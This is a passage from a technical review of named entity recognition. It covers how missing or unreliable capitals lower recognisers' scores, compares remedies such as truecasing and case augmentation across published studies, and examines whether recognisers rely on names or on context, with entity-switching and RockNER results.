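The near-zero score on lower-cased English CoNLL-2003 is much lower than similar systems scored on the same test in other studies. The table below compares it with the scores of two such systems, both without ELMo. Mayhew and colleagues trained one for their 2020 paper. The other is from *reproducing "ner and pos when nothing is capitalized"* (Kuster, Filipek and Muppirala, 2021), a university course project that rebuilt the 2020 paper's experiments.

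| BiLSTM-CRF on CoNLL-2003 | Original | Lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Bodapati and colleagues | 90.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayhew and colleagues | 90.2 | 24.3 |
| Kuster and colleagues | 90.63 | 81.47 |

The three systems' scores differ by at most 0.6 points on ordinary text but by up to 81 points in lower case. Kuster and colleagues compared their lower-case score of 81.47 with the original study's 34.46 and wrote that they had no firm idea why theirs was so much higher. The original recogniser used ELMo and theirs did not, but this does not explain the gap, because the other two systems without ELMo scored below 34.46.

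The word vectors could account for some of the spread. If Bodapati and colleagues used cased vectors, lower-casing may have turned "baghdad" into an unknown word. The "Ohio" error fits this. The other two systems used GloVe vectors. Those in the 2020 system were certainly lower-case, so it still had a vector for "baghdad", but its score fell to 24.3 anyway. Its network must have relied heavily on the letters.

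Chance may also play a part. Developers choose their settings, and often when to stop training, by the score on text with ordinary capitals. One network may reach 90 by relying mostly on word vectors and another by relying mostly on capitals, and that procedure doesn't favour the first over the second. Kuster and colleagues similarly suggest that models trained on cased text may be highly unstable on uncased text. An easy way to find out would be to train the same system ten times with different random starting values and report all ten lower-case scores, but none of the three papers reports doing so.

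The 2021 figure calls for some caution. The students had no access to the original code, and their recogniser did far worse than the original on tweets, so it may have differed in other ways. Their part-of-speech result, however, matches the original well. Accuracy fell from 97.30 to 88.29, and a version without the final CRF layer gave almost the same average over cased and uncased text. The effect on part-of-speech tagging looks stable, but the size of the effect on NER depends on details that nobody has identified.

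### The conflict over OntoNotes

Bodapati and colleagues found that lower-casing OntoNotes reduced a BiLSTM-CRF's score from 87.6 to 38.9. Mayhew and colleagues (2020) also tested a BiLSTM-CRF on OntoNotes, but its score fell only from 87.3 to 83.5. In their experiments, the same design fell from 90.2 to 24.3 on CoNLL-2003 and from 41.0 to 15.7 on WNUT17.

A BiLSTM-CRF trained on lower-cased OntoNotes scored 83.2 and 83.4 in two studies, so they agree about how much information the text contains without its capitals. The surprising 83.5 is as good as these scores, although the recogniser that achieved it had never trained on lower-cased copies. Apparently it lost only the information in the capitals.

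Lower-case GloVe vectors may have helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because they did not prevent the drop for the same design on CoNLL-2003. OntoNotes is larger and more varied, so training on it might make a network depend less on capitals, but the BiLSTM-CRF that fell to 38.9 was also trained on OntoNotes. Lower-case vectors and a million words of training text might together let a network learn enough about individual words to do without capitals. The score of 81.47 in the 2021 reproduction shows that such a recogniser can still perform well on lower-cased text, although that score came from the smaller dataset.

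A mistake in the experiment or the table is also possible. If the researchers had accidentally lower-cased the training text in this one case, the score would be very close to the 83.4 they reported. The same row of results has another oddity, which is that adding a truecaser raised the recogniser's lower-case score by 60 points on CoNLL-2003 and 14.5 on WNUT17 but reduced it by 2.4 on OntoNotes. None of this proves an error, and Mayhew and colleagues do not comment on the 83.4. Until someone repeats the experiment, 38.9 is the safer estimate for an ordinary BiLSTM-CRF on lower-cased OntoNotes, partly because the linear CRF in the same study fell to a similar level.

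### The conflict over German

German is the other case where published results disagree. In Bodapati and colleagues' tests, the BiLSTM-CRF fell from 79.5 to 6.5 and the linear CRF from 68.4 to 11.8. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) reports a side experiment on lower-cased German CoNLL-2003 data, in which the recogniser fell only from 82.65 to 73.61. The recogniser lost more than 30 points in English and Czech.

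They explain the difference by German spelling, in which every noun has a capital, so a capital is much weaker evidence of a name than it is in English or Czech. This is true, but it explains only part of the result, because names are nouns too and a small letter is still strong evidence against a name. The earlier calculation can be repeated with another invented number. If 30 per cent of the words outside names have a capital in German, instead of 5 per cent, and the rest stays the same, a capital multiplies the odds of a name by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, compared with 19 in English. A small letter multiplies them by 0.05/0.70, or 1/14, which is not much milder than the English 1/19. Odds of 2 to 1 become 1 to 7, and the probability drops to 12.5 per cent. A recogniser that learned this pattern from its training text should collapse on lower-cased German, as both systems in the 2019 study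 did.

The spelling could still matter indirectly. A German recogniser has to separate names from many capitalised common nouns using only the words themselves and their context, so it may rely on those clues more than an English recogniser does. But Bodapati and colleagues trained recognisers on the same dataset, with the same nouns, and their scores still collapsed when the capitals were removed.

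A difference between the systems seems a more likely explanation. Náplava and colleagues used a newer design, published by Straková, Straka and Hajič in 2019, and do not say which pretrained vectors they used for each language. If the German version used vectors from an uncased model and the English version used cased vectors, the German scores would fall less for reasons unrelated to the language. Running both designs on lower-cased German with the same vectors would settle the question, but no one appears to have done it.

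## Remedies for missing or unreliable capitals

Most of the lost accuracy comes from a mismatch between the training text and the text the recogniser is used on, so the obvious remedy is to make the two alike. A developer can remove the capitals from both, restore them in text that lacks them (truecasing), or train the recogniser on both capitalised and lowercased text (case augmentation). In 2019, *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* and a study by Bodapati and colleagues compared all three. These methods change the text rather than the recogniser's design, so anyone who can retrain a recogniser can apply them.

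### Removing the capitals everywhere

A developer can make a neural recogniser ignore case by lower-casing every sentence, both in training and in use. Lower-casing in use is necessary because the recogniser was not trained on capitals. Cased and uncased versions of a test set then get the same score. In a linear CRF, the developer can instead drop the features that depend on case.

Discarding case makes recognition worse on well-formed text. On the original English CoNLL-2003 test set, Bodapati and colleagues found that it lowered the score of the linear CRF by 5.5 points, the BiLSTM-CRF by 5.1 and the BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo by 2.9. The linear CRF lost more in Dutch and German, about 15 points in each. In one tweet, the case-blind recogniser missed the place name Raging Waters, which the BiLSTM-CRFs that could use its capitals marked as a location.

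Better pretraining reduces the harm from missing capitals. Mayhew and colleagues fed vectors from an uncased BERT into a BiLSTM-CRF and got 91.0 on lower-cased CoNLL-2003, slightly more than the 90.2 that their BiLSTM-CRF without BERT scored on the text with its capitals. The smaller cased BERT, a fairer comparison, scored 92.4, which suggests that capitals were still worth a point or so, although that model was also given more of each document.

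The loss from lower-casing also depends on how consistently writers use capitals. On the tweets and other noisy text of WNUT17, a BiLSTM-CRF scored 41.0 with ordinary training on the original text and 41.1 with everything lower-cased. Part-of-speech tagging on newspaper text loses only 0.4 points.

### Restoring the capitals

*ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* used a truecaser that works on single characters, following a design that Susanto, Chieu and Lu published in 2016. The program lower-cases a sentence and splits it into characters, including the spaces. A two-layer bidirectional LSTM passes over them and gives each character c a vector h_c, which depends on the characters on both sides. The last layer turns that vector into two probabilities:

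d_c = softmax(W h_c)

W is a matrix of learned weights that produces two scores, one for a capital and one for a small letter, and softmax converts them into probabilities. Given "name was alan", a good truecaser assigns a high probability of a capital to the first letter of "alan" and a low one to every other letter. Training needs no human annotation, because any well-edited text provides both the input (its lower-cased version) and the correct output (the original).

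Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth trained their truecaser on Wikipedia sentences. Its word-level F1 was 93.01 on other Wikipedia sentences, 86.22 on the Penn Treebank test sections and 77.35 on the CoNLL-2003 test set. Some errors were clear mistakes, such as producing "Mr. susulu" or leaving "Federal" and "Central" in lower case. But the researchers attributed much of the drop to the datasets. Capitalisation is a convention, and CoNLL-2003 often breaks it. For example, one list of league games prints the home team in capitals, but the lowercased text "hartford 4 boston 2" doesn't show which team was at home.

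A recogniser trained on the original CoNLL-2003 text has learned these quirks, and a truecaser cannot reproduce them. When the researchers truecased only the test text, F1 was 82.93, up from 34.46 on lower-cased text but 9.5 points below the score on the original text. Discarding case would have lowered F1 by only about three points. Bodapati and colleagues used Stanford's CoreNLP truecaser instead, and scores on well-formed English text fell by 5.1 to 6.2 points across three systems and two datasets.

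The truecaser's mistakes probably do more harm than you would expect from their number. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a lowercase first letter divided the odds that a word was a name by 19. A recogniser trained on ordinary text applies this kind of penalty to every name the truecaser leaves in lowercase. These are likely to be rare names such as Susulu, for which the recogniser has little other evidence.

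Truecasing the training text as well raised the score to 90.25. The training data then includes the truecaser's mistakes alongside the correct tags, so the recogniser can learn how reliable restored capitals are. The score is about a point better than discarding case, but the truecaser must run on every sentence the recogniser processes.

Developers also build truecasers to make speech recognition transcripts easier for people to read. *Universal-2-TF* (2025) describes a neural system that adds punctuation, capitals and written number formats to transcripts. These transcripts still won't match a name recogniser's training text unless that text has gone through the same system.

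### Training on both forms

Case augmentation is the simplest of the three remedies to implement. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth added a lower-cased copy of the CoNLL-2003 training set to the original, with the tags unchanged, and trained one recogniser on both. Because this doubles the training text, they also tried lower-casing a random half of the original sentences instead. Bodapati and colleagues added both a lower-case and an upper-case copy. In all these versions, the trained recogniser receives new text with its case unchanged, so it can still use any capitals.

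The half-and-half version resembles dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one part. Here, each sentence loses all its capitals with probability p. Ordinary training has p = 0, discarding case has p = 1, and the half-and-half version has p = 0.5. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 did slightly worse than 0.5.

The invented numbers from the earlier calculation show what the lower-cased sentences change. In that example, 95 per cent of name words and 5 per cent of other words had a capital. If half the training sentences lose their capitals, the shares drop to 47.5 and 2.5 per cent. A capital still multiplies the odds of a name by 19, but a small letter now multiplies them by

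0.525/0.975 = 0.54

instead of 1/19. If the context favours a name by 2 to 1, the odds become 1.08 to 1, and the recogniser just manages to mark the name. It pays for this in ordinary sentences, where a small letter really is strong evidence against a name and now counts for too little. A network that takes in the whole sentence can avoid the trade-off by learning to give a small letter weight only when other words in the sentence have capitals. Mixed training text contains plenty of examples of both situations.

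This table gives the CoNLL-2003 results from *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, with the averages Kuster and colleagues got when they rebuilt the experiment in 2021. Each average is the mean of the scores on the cased and uncased test sets.

| Treatment of the text | Cased F1 | Uncased F1 | Average | Average, Kuster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cased training | 92.45 | 34.46 | 63.46 | 86.05 |
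| Everything lower-cased | 89.32 | 89.32 | 89.32 | 89.72 |
| Cased plus uncased training | 91.67 | 89.31 | 90.49 | 89.38 |
| Half the training sentences lower-cased | 91.68 | 89.05 | 90.37 | 90.19 |
| Test text truecased | 82.93 | 82.93 | 82.93 | 80.89 |
| Training and test text truecased | 90.25 | 90.25 | 90.25 | 88.43 |

Some form of mixed training scored best in both studies, but the margins were so small that the order of the leading methods could easily be chance. In the original study, the doubled training set came first. In the reproduction, the half-and-half version came first, lower-casing everything second and the doubled set third. Truecasing only the test text trailed the best method by more than seven points in both studies, so its poor result is much less likely to be chance.

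An equal average also assumes that half of the text in use has no capitals, which few developers would expect. The original study's scores allow a rough estimate for other proportions. Mixed training lowers the score on cased text by 0.78 points and raises it on uncased text by 54.85, so it matches ordinary training overall when about 1.4 per cent of the text lacks capitals. In the reproduction, where ordinary training reduced scores on uncased text much less, the doubled set would need about 7 per cent. The half-and-half version scored 0.2 points higher than ordinary training even on cased text, so it needed no minimum share of uncased text.

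Bodapati and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more systems and languages. Discarding case and truecasing each have a single score that applies to the original, lower-case and upper-case test sets. The team had no truecaser for Spanish, Dutch or German.

| System and dataset | Ordinary training, original text | Case discarded | Test text truecased | Mixed training: original | Lower case | Upper case |
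|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CRF, CoNLL English | 89.2 | 83.7 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, CoNLL English | 90.8 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 90.4 | 85.3 | 83.8 |
| With ELMo, CoNLL English | 92.0 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, OntoNotes | 87.6 | 83.2 | 81.7 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 82.6 |
| With ELMo, OntoNotes | 88.7 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, Spanish | 85.4 | 77.8 | – | 85.3 | 78.4 | 76.5 |
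| BiLSTM-CRF, Dutch | 87.3 | 77.7 | – | 84.8 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| BiLSTM-CRF, German | 79.5 | 69.8 | – | 76.8 | 69.7 | 69.7 |

Mixed training raised the BiLSTM-CRF's score on lower-cased English from 0.4 to 85.3 and lowered its score on the original text by 0.4 points. On lower-cased text, mixed training did about as well as discarding case, except in Dutch, where it was 2.7 points worse. The upper-case copies also helped, raising the BiLSTM-CRF's score on OntoNotes in full capitals from 15.5 to 82.6.

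"Negligible" describes the drop on original text better for English and Spanish than for Dutch and German, where the BiLSTM-CRF lost 2.5 and 2.7 points. The linear CRF lost more than the BiLSTM-CRF in every language, from 1.0 point in English to 6.6 in German. The odds calculation would predict this for a system that gives each clue a fixed weight, though features for neighbouring words may let a linear CRF adjust somewhat. On OntoNotes with the extra copies, the CoreNLP toolkit could not train the linear CRF even on a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory.

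Other kinds of augmentation can also lower scores on clean text more than the English results suggest. *QueryNER* (2024) is a dataset for dividing shoppers' search queries into labelled segments. Adding misspelt and shuffled copies of the training queries improved scores on queries altered in the same ways, but lowered the score on clean queries by about two points.

For part-of-speech tagging, mixed training again worked best, and the evidence is more consistent. The averages in the original study were 93.26 for ordinary training, 97.57 for the doubled training set and 97.61 for the half-and-half version. Kuster and colleagues also found a benefit with their rebuilt tagger, and the doubled set came first on all three further datasets they tried. The one exception came when they replaced ELMo with word2vec vectors, and truecasing the training and test text came out half a point ahead.

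### Truecasing as pretraining

Mayhew and colleagues found another use for a truecaser in 2020. Instead of rewriting the text, they left it alone and gave the recogniser the truecaser's guesses as an additional input. For each letter i, they took the vector c_i that their BiLSTM-CRF had learned for that letter and appended the truecaser's two probabilities d_i:

v_i = [c_i ; d_i]

Each learned letter vector had 16 numbers, and the combined vector had 18. A small convolutional network turned the combined vectors of a word's letters into a single vector, which the recogniser joined to the word's GloVe vector and passed to the BiLSTM-CRF. The truecaser's weights stayed fixed while the recogniser trained. The recogniser trained on the truecaser's guesses, including wrong ones, so it had a chance to learn how reliable they were.

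The team also trained the truecaser on 24 million words of web text, edited so that most of the remaining capitals belonged to names. They changed the first word of each sentence to its most common form, so "For" became "for". They lowercased titles and most names of months and days, but not "April" or "May", which can be people's names. They left out sentences in which more than a fifth of the words were capitalized, to keep headlines such as "Man Bites Dog In Pajamas" from misleading the truecaser. During training, they kept the capitals in a fifth of the input sentences, which taught the truecaser to preserve existing capitals as well as add missing ones.

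With ordinary cased training, this raised the score on lower-cased CoNLL-2003 from 24.3 to 84.5 and left the score on the original text almost unchanged (90.2 to 90.3). On WNUT17, the score on the original text also rose, by 2.7 points, while on OntoNotes both scores fell slightly. The average improvement was about 24 points over the three uncased test sets, mostly because of CoNLL-2003, and 12.5 points over the cased and uncased sets together. The paper wrongly gives 12.5 as the average for uncased data.

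In the same experiments, plain case augmentation beat the truecaser on all three lower-cased test sets, scoring 87.9 against 84.5 on CoNLL-2003, 84.3 against 81.1 on OntoNotes and 34.8 against 30.2 on WNUT17. The truecaser was clearly better only on WNUT17 with its original case, where it scored 43.7 against 38.6. On these scores, the truecaser's extra network is hard to justify for handling missing capitals in edited text.

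The truecaser was more useful when combined with training on lower-cased text, which suits cases where a developer knows the input is uncased or has decided to lower-case it. In this setting, it added an average of 1.4 points to a BiLSTM-CRF with GloVe vectors. With uncased BERT vectors, the average gain was 0.3 points, presumably because BERT had already learned much of the information the truecaser provides.

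Surprisingly, a more accurate truecaser did not necessarily make a better recogniser. The team trained and tested the same recogniser on lower-cased CoNLL-2003 with truecasers from different sources.

| Source of the truecaser's training text | Truecasing F1, over letters | NER F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No truecaser | 0.0 | 87.4 |
| Wikipedia | 63.7 | 87.4 |
| Edited web text | 58.6 | 88.3 |
| CoNLL-2003 training set | 81.9 | 85.3 |
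| The original capitals (a perfect truecaser) | 100.0 | 90.4 |

A truecaser can score fairly well by capitalising "I", "Mrs." and the first word of every sentence, none of which helps to find names. One that capitalised only names, and all of them, would score poorly by the usual measure but be very useful. This explains why the edited web text did better than Wikipedia, but not why the truecaser trained on CoNLL-2003 left the recogniser worse off than no truecaser at all. Mayhew and colleagues suspect that this truecaser memorised the names in the training set. The recogniser would then have learned to rely on predicted capitals, just as an ordinary recogniser relies on real ones, because they were nearly always right in training. It would have been misled when the truecaser missed new names in the test set.

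A further experiment on WNUT17 supports this account. Training a new truecaser together with the recogniser, starting from random weights, gave an NER F1 of 47.7, the best published score on that dataset at the time. Fine-tuning an already trained truecaser on WNUT17 produced more accurate capitals but an NER F1 of only 46.3. The new truecaser's early predictions were useless, which may have led the recogniser to learn from context before they improved. This evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is 1.4 points on a small test set.

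### Tests on tweets

Lower-casing a whole test set is artificial. Tweets mix ordinary capitals, missing capitals and text in all capitals. Both 2019 teams also tested whether their remedies helped on tweets, using recognisers trained on CoNLL-2003 news.

Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth tested name recognition on 3,580 tweets from the Broad Twitter Corpus. They scored mention detection, meaning whether the recogniser marked the right words as a name, regardless of type. They deleted the recogniser's "miscellaneous" predictions because the corpus has no such type. Kuster and colleagues later repeated the test.

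| Treatment of the text | Original study | Kuster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cased training | 58.63 | 33.24 |
| Everything lower-cased | 53.13 | 14.54 |
| Cased plus uncased training | 66.14 | 31.31 |
| Half the training sentences lower-cased | 64.69 | 32.94 |
| Test text truecased | 58.22 | 23.45 |
| Training and test text truecased | 62.66 | 29.19 |

In the original study, mixed training improved the score by 7.5 points. Lower-casing everything gave a worse result than doing nothing, so the capitals in tweets, though unreliable, evidently still carry useful information.

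Bodapati and colleagues used a different set of tweets and counted an entity as correct only if both its words and its type were right. Mixed training raised the linear CRF's score from 24.4 to 28.2, the BiLSTM-CRF's from 18.1 to 21.2 and the ELMo version's from 31.6 to 34.6. Discarding case lowered the linear CRF's score by 4.1 points, raised the BiLSTM-CRF's by 2.2 and hardly changed the ELMo version's. The BiLSTM-CRF with mixed training found both "Raging Waters", where the capitals help, and the all-caps "OHIO", where they mislead. The best score was still only 34.6, so most of the difficulty of tweets comes from something other than their capitals.

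Kuster and colleagues did not reproduce the gain. Their mixed-case recognisers did slightly worse on tweets than the ordinary one, and all their scores were far below the original study's. They suspected that the original recogniser had used dropout without the paper mentioning it. Another possibility is that their recogniser had little to gain from mixed-case training because it depended on capitals much less than the original did. After ordinary training, it still scored 81.47 on lower-cased news.

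Mixed training may also be the wrong choice for tweets as people write them, when tagged tweets are available for training. On WNUT17, whose training set already has erratic capitals, adding lower-cased copies reduced the BiLSTM-CRF's score on the original test text from 41.0 to 38.6, though it raised its score on the lower-cased text from 15.7 to 34.8.

### Case augmentation in current recognisers

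Case augmentation is easy to obtain but does not appear to have become standard practice. One example is spaCy, a widely used open-source library for processing text. In *Introducing spaCy v2.2*, Explosion, the company that maintains the library, acknowledges trouble with inconsistent capitals and describes a new training procedure for its own models. The procedure replaces quotation marks and similar tokens in randomly chosen inputs and gives each of those inputs a 50 per cent chance of being converted to lower case. Explosion called the policy experimental and published no scores for it.

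spaCy's current documentation, *Top-level Functions*, lists a function that lower-cases a chosen percentage of the training texts. But the setting that applies such functions is empty by default, so developers who train their own recogniser get no case augmentation unless they turn it on. The spaCy training guide also shows how to write a custom function that produces alternating capitals, as in "SpOnGeBoB cAsE". For full capitals, the add-on library Augmenty has an upper-casing function, and its *Getting Started* guide shows how to load it with one line of code.

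Recent research papers seldom mention the technique. In *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, Graehl (2026) fine-tuned XLM-R-large, a multilingual relative of BERT, to find personal information in 35 languages. The main training recipe covers the mix of human and machine annotation, the weight given to words outside names, and whether to include neighbouring sentences, but not altered capitals. The tagger scored 88.2 on human-annotated text in seven languages, against 69.1 for GLiNER2, a published model that scores whole stretches of text against entity types the user names. The score counts regions marked for removal and ignores their types.

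No published test from 2024 to 2026 appears to measure the effect of adding case augmentation to a current encoder or span-based recogniser. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from *The Million-Label NER* (2026), which reports results for four sizes of a GLiNER model on datasets it had not been trained on. They scored between 70.0 and 72.1 on the Broad Twitter Corpus and between 61.6 and 66.5 on CoNLL-2003. A recogniser that performed very poorly whenever capitals were erratic would be unlikely to do better on tweets than on edited news. However, the two datasets differ in their entity types and annotation rules, and only a lower-cased copy of the same test set could measure the effect of case directly.

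Some older tools that are still in use remain just as fragile. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) tested several recognisers on aviation records from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which are in full capitals. The name finder in NLTK, a long-established Python toolkit, labelled every name it found in these records an organisation. When the researchers lower-cased the records, it found no names at all.

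## Whether systems read the sentence or recognise the name

A capital letter suggests that a word is a name, but rarely shows what kind. To choose between a person, a place and an organisation, a recogniser can use internal evidence, from the name itself, or external evidence, from the words around it. David McDonald drew this distinction in 1993. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, illustrate it with the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". "Nicholas" is a common first name and "-ov" is a common ending for Slavic surnames, so the name looks like a person's. The context independently gives the same answer, because only a person can abdicate. X in "X abdicated the throne" is therefore a person even if the reader has never seen the name.

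Other contexts indicate the type almost as clearly. In "The flight to X leaves in two hours" X is a place, and in "The CEO of X resigned" it is an organisation. But many sentences would fit several types of name, so a system has to choose using internal evidence, meaning the name itself. This becomes a fault, which researchers call name regularity bias, when the system chooses a type from the name even though the surrounding words point to another type.

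This bias is hard to see in ordinary test scores because, in edited news, a name and its context nearly always indicate the same entity type. Researchers have had to separate the two by hiding one, swapping names, or searching for the rare sentences in which they conflict.

### Hiding the name or the sentence

Agarwal and colleagues trained versions of a BiLSTM-CRF that had access to only part of the input. The words-only version predicted each word's type from its GloVe vector alone, using logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The context-only version kept both LSTMs and tagged each word from the left-to-right summary of the words before it and the right-to-left summary of the words after it, without using the word itself.

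They also fine-tuned one copy of BERT on single words. For the context-only test, they took an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and replaced the words of each test sentence, one at a time, with a token the model had never used. The F1 scores below are for single words instead of whole names, so they are not strictly comparable with those in earlier tables. The Wikipedia column shows scores for systems trained on CoNLL-2003.

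| System | CoNLL-2003 | Wikipedia | MUC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF, full | 91.0 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Words only | 77.2 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| Context only | 59.8 | 30.2 | 61.1 |
| BERT, full | 92.5 | 75.2 | 96.7 |
| Words only | 80.3 | 58.0 | 76.5 |
| Context only | 51.6 | 52.2 | 73.5 |

Systems given only the words scored higher in every case than systems given only the context. Even a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data scored 67.7 on CoNLL-2003, more than either context-only system. The table does well there because about 65 per cent of the name words in the test set also occur in the training set. For the Wikipedia text, that share is 42 per cent, and the table's score drops to 39.8.

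Agarwal and colleagues conclude that recognisers learn mostly word types. That seems to explain most of the score, but the full BiLSTM-CRF scored nearly 14 points more than the words-only version, and those extra points must come from the surrounding words and tags.

BERT's context-only score on CoNLL-2003 probably understates how well it can recognise names from context. The token used to hide words was absent from fine-tuning, which created a mismatch between training and test like the one that sharply lowered scores on lower-cased text. Its precision was 43.1 and its recall 64.1, which means it marked many hidden ordinary words as names.

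Some of the contextual cues the systems learned were also specific to one dataset. In the CoNLL-2003 test set, 32 per cent of organisations appear in sports results formatted like "France 0 Italy 1". In MUC-6, 35 per cent of people follow a title such as "Mr." or "President", compared with under 3 per cent in CoNLL-2003. A recogniser that has learned to label the name before a score as a team is using external evidence, but the Wikipedia text contains no such scores.

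Another version of the BiLSTM-CRF had two learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale the word's vector and the context's vector before the model combines them. On name words, the word gate averaged 0.83 when the tag was right and 0.65 when it was wrong, while the context gate averaged 0.91 in both cases. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the system relies too much on the word. This evidence is weak because the context gate averaged higher than the word gate in both cases, and a gate's size does not show how much its vector affects the tag.

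### What people can infer from the context

A low context-only score is a failing only if the context is enough to identify the entity type. To find out how often it is, Agarwal and colleagues hid one word in each of 220 CoNLL-2003 examples and asked people to identify its entity type. They chose 200 examples that the context-only BiLSTM-CRF had got wrong and 20 that it had got right.

Three annotators read each sentence and chose one or more labels from person, organisation, location, miscellaneous and "not a name". The label with the most votes counted as the human answer. Every batch of ten included a repeated item and an item identical or similar to one in the instructions. The researchers dropped anyone who answered the repeated item inconsistently or got the instruction item wrong.

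People correctly identified the type of 17 of the 20 words that the system had got right, and 47 (23.5 per cent) of the 200 it had got wrong. For another 55.5 per cent of those 200, a majority agreed on a wrong type, and for the remaining 21 per cent there was no majority. So in 76.5 per cent of the examples the system got wrong, people couldn't infer the type from the context either.

This figure applies only to words that a machine had already failed on, so it would be a mistake to read it as the share of all names that people cannot infer. A rough estimate for names in general is possible. The context-only system found 52.1 per cent of the name words. If people match it on 85 per cent of those and recover 23.5 per cent of the rest, they get

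0.521 × 0.85 + 0.479 × 0.235 = 0.56

or a little over half. The estimate is shaky, because it rests partly on 20 examples and because some of the hidden words were not names at all. In "Brazilian defender Vampeta ___ Belgian striker Luc Nilis" the missing word is "and", and two of the three annotators guessed a person.

People clearly did better than the models on some sentences. In one, the word before "'s debts" was hidden, and the rest of the sentence described a producer of nickel, copper and platinum. Two of three annotators chose organisation, while the BiLSTM-CRF and BERT both labelled the word as not a name. But BERT was right on about half of the examples that people got wrong. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that similar contexts appeared in its training data, which is plausible because the dataset contains so many sports tables.

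Another group of annotators saw the same 200 words without the sentences around them. They got 132 right, or 66 per cent, against 47 for those who saw only the sentence. The comparison again favours the word, because the researchers had picked examples that a system had got wrong from context. Several mistakes came from the dataset's labelling conventions. "Philadelphia" in CoNLL-2003 is usually a sports team, and therefore an organisation, but people who see the word alone call it a place.

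### The same sentences with names from different countries

Hiding a word produces a sentence that no recogniser would process in use. Entity switching avoids this by substituting another real name. In *Entity-Switched Datasets*, Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020) replaced every person in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the same person, for example John Smith, matching first names to first names, surnames to surnames and full names to full names. They did this with 20 names for each of the 15 most populous countries and averaged the results. For the United States they added a second list, with Native American and African American names and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. For China they used separate lists for the mainland and Taiwan.

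The three systems tested were a BiLSTM-CRF that used only word vectors, one that also read each word's letters, and the large uncased BERT, all trained on the original data. The scores are F1 for person names alone, again counted by word.

| Names in the test set | BiLSTM-CRF, words | BiLSTM-CRF, words and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| United States, common | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
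| India | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopia | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| Nigeria | 94.1 | 96.8 | 93.8 |
| United States, second list | 90.2 | 90.7 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

Every row uses the same sentences, so only the names can explain the differences. A recogniser that relied only on context would score the same throughout. With Vietnamese names, BERT's precision barely changed, at 98.0, but its recall fell from 98.1 to 84.2. It missed people or gave them another type, but rarely labelled anything else as a person.

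All three systems scored higher with common American names than with the original ones, presumably because Reuters reported on people from all over the world and the switch gave them very familiar names. BERT was the best of the three on the original names but the worst on Ethiopian, Nigerian and Filipino ones, so a ranking on the standard test doesn't hold for every group of people. The pattern was similar on the newswire part of OntoNotes, where BERT scored 96.9 with the original names, 96.6 with Indian names and 90.5 with Vietnamese ones.

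A few names scored far below their country's average. With the word-based BiLSTM-CRF, "Trinity Washington" scored 37.8 and "My On" 37.9. Both consist of words that usually mean something else in English news. The combinations may also be unusual, because the researchers paired first names with surnames at random. But "My On" alone cannot explain the Vietnamese result, because without it the system's average would rise only from 84.2 to 86.6.

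The team then also replaced the names of places and organisations, swapping banks for other banks and newspapers for other newspapers so that the sentences still made sense. BERT's F1 over all types fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and 88.2 with Vietnamese ones. The word-based BiLSTM-CRF's fell much further, from 91.2 to 80.7 and 73.6.

One of the recogniser's errors comes from a football report. In the original, Japan begins "the defence of their Asian Cup title" by beating Syria, and the recogniser labelled both countries as locations. In the Vietnamese version, Long An beats Bac Lieu. The recogniser missed "Long An" and labelled "Bac Lieu" a person, although two opponents in a match should be the same kind of entity. The answer key labels both as locations. If they are read as clubs, labelling them organisations is also defensible under the CoNLL rules, but nothing in the sentence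 suggests that either is a person.

These errors matter in practice because they affect some people more than others. If a program uses a recogniser to remove names from documents, it is more likely to leave people with Vietnamese or Indonesian names identifiable.

### New names and new context words

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) tried to make the swaps as hard as possible and to change the context too. They used the OntoNotes test set, keeping the eleven entity types that cover names and leaving out dates, amounts and numbers.

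For each name, a program found the matching entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, looked up its class, and drew another member of that class. For example, it could replace "Beijing" with "Bari" because Wikidata classes both as a "big city". For people, the team combined first, middle and last names at random. To change the context, they hid up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and had BERT suggest replacements. They used suggestions that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th, which tend to be grammatical but unexpected.

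The table gives F1 for five of the systems they tested. RoBERTa is a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text, and Flair is a toolkit that adds a character-level language model to a BiLSTM-CRF.

| System | Original | New names | New context words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| BERT-CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
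| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa-CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

RoBERTa-CRF's score fell 29 points when names were replaced and only five when context words were replaced. Lin and colleagues conclude that recognisers memorise patterns in names and make poor use of context. The way the team chose the replacements affects how far the scores support this conclusion. According to a footnote, they fed each candidate name to the tested systems as a sentence of its own and kept only the names that the systems got wrong. They also kept only the rewritten contexts that lowered the BiLSTM-CRF's score.

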